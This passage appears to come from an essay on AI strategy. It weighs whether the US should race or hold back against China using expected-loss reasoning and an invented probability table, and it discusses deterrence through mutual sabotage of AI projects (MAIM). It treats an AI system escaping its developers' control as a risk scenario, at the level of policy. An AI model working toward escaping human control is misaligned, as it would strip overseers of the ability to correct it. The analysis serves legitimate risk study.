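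Restraint is better if the probability of losing control, multiplied by the harm it would cause, is greater than the probability of falling behind multiplied by its harm. Someone who thinks that losing control is both more likely and worse can choose restraint without giving any numbers, and someone who thinks the same of falling behind can choose to race. Many people probably think that falling behind is more likely but that losing control would be worse. They have to compare how much more likely the first is with how much worse the second would be. If losing control would be 50 times as bad, and falling behind is ten times as likely, restraint is better whether the probability of losing control is 5% or 0.001%.

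This works because the table includes only the two disasters. If restraint also delays new medicines, the absolute probabilities matter again, because a large relative difference between two tiny risks may not justify the delay. For the same reason, the break-even probability of a precaution depends on what must be given up to take it.

Each policy also carries both risks, which the comparison ignores. The United States could race and still fall behind, or hold back and still suffer a disaster that began in a Chinese laboratory. The comparison should account for how much each policy changes each risk. Restraint is better if the reduction in the chance of losing control, multiplied by L1, is greater than the increase in the chance of falling behind, multiplied by L2.

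Both changes depend on China. The probabilities in the next table are invented and describe the outcomes from the American point of view. The expected losses are in units of L2, assuming for simplicity that the two disasters never happen together.

| Who races | Loss of control | United States falls behind | Expected loss if L1 = L2 | Expected loss if L1 = 5 × L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
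| Only the United States | 8% | 5% | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Only China | 8% | 40% | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Neither | 3% | 20% | 0.23 | 0.35 |

If the disasters are equally bad, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. If China's leaders face the same choice, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and both end up worse off than if neither had. A RAND model, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that incentives will keep favouring faster development until countries can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks.

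If losing control is five times as bad as falling behind, the best American policy is to do whatever China does. With these probabilities, that holds whenever the loss from losing control (L1) is between three and ten times the loss from falling behind (L2). Above ten times, the United States should hold back even if China races. Root (2026) finds a related result using a series of game models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, where adding shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. Making the shared disaster worse can change the best policy even if nobody revises the disaster's probability.

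American officials would still have to judge how China would respond. Suppose that L1 is five times L2 and that China would certainly race if the United States did. Restraint is then better if the chance that China would match it is above about 22%. If China's decision did not depend on America's, the chance that China holds back would have to be above 50%. Two officials who agree about the danger of AI and how bad each disaster would be could therefore disagree about the policy if only one of them thinks American restraint would influence Beijing.

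An agreement that both sides could check would make restraint more likely to last. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that such an agreement is hard to achieve because military and civilian AI often work in the same way, so inspectors would have to look deep into each country's military and commercial secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance by giving them distinct hardware. That might help limit military uses, but it would do less about a civilian system that escaped its developer's control.

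James Fearon questions how large L2 is. His chapter argues that nuclear powers would remain vulnerable to one another even with AGI, because states can hide, move and multiply their weapons, and no attacker could test a complex first strike beforehand. He thinks it "not likely" that AGI could give an attacker high confidence of destroying a well-prepared nuclear force. A country that fell behind might lose wealth and influence, but its rival still could not safely conquer it. This weakens the case both for racing and for attacking whoever is ahead. Fearon bases his argument on likelihood. He says he can't completely rule out a deliberate first strike, but he does not think this non-zero risk should decide policy.

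### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that rival states could enforce restraint by threatening one another's AI projects. A state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and presents it as both a strategy and a description of the great powers' current situation.

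"Superintelligence Strategy" makes strong claims about likelihood. It calls loss of control "highly likely" if a state lets AI systems improve their successors at full speed, and predicts that people in a race might tolerate a "double-digit" percentage risk of it. By contrast, Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, set a limit of three in a million for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times higher. The paper's argument also relies on severity, because a rival's superintelligence has to look dangerous enough to be worth an attack. The claim that mere rumours of a project could cause alarm requires only that the danger be possible.

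In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr objects that the threat of sabotage is not credible, that intelligence about a rival's progress is unreliable, and that there is no clear threshold at which to attack. For sabotage to work, the attacker has to recognise the danger in time, be willing to act, and succeed. If each step has a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is 34%, well short of "assured". Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

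Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, observes that nuclear threats deter even when people doubt that anyone would carry them out, because leaders take even a small chance of catastrophic loss seriously. He adds that a precise "redline" can let an opponent safely go right up to it, when a vaguer threat might have kept the opponent further away. So a government may have a good reason to say only that retaliation is possible. But it says this to influence a rival, and the public and its own officials still need to know how likely an attack is.

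Mueller's point applies best to large attacks. Threats of retaliation would do less to prevent small acts of sabotage, because a state might expect them to go untraced. A state might also have no wish to attack. If China planned to let American companies do the pioneering work and then copy it, destroying their data centres would be counterproductive.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer MAIM's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that capable states "would likely" threaten to sabotage projects they saw as imminent threats to their survival, and that the right measures could make this situation more stable. Root's models give their argument some support, since mutual sabotage is the equilibrium in the modeled race between the United States and China, meaning neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. But that result follows from the models' payoffs and is not evidence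 of how often real leaders would take such a risk.

Other RAND researchers have looked for policies that would be useful whether or not an attack is likely. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a rival has less reason to launch one. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that a country's gains from AI depend on what is left after accidents and misuse, so managing those risks is part of competing. If Jackson is right, some safety measures reduce both the chance of losing control and the chance of falling behind, and a government can adopt them without deciding which danger is greater. Because these measures cost money, the government still needs some idea of how much they would help.

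MAIM needs data centres that a rival can damage, while resilience makes them harder to damage. Mueller notes that a country might even leave its own data centres exposed to reassure others. The choice between MAIM and resilience depends on two conditional probabilities. One is the probability that a rival will attack data centres if it can easily destroy them. The other is the probability that it will do something worse if it believes it will soon be unable to stop the project at all.
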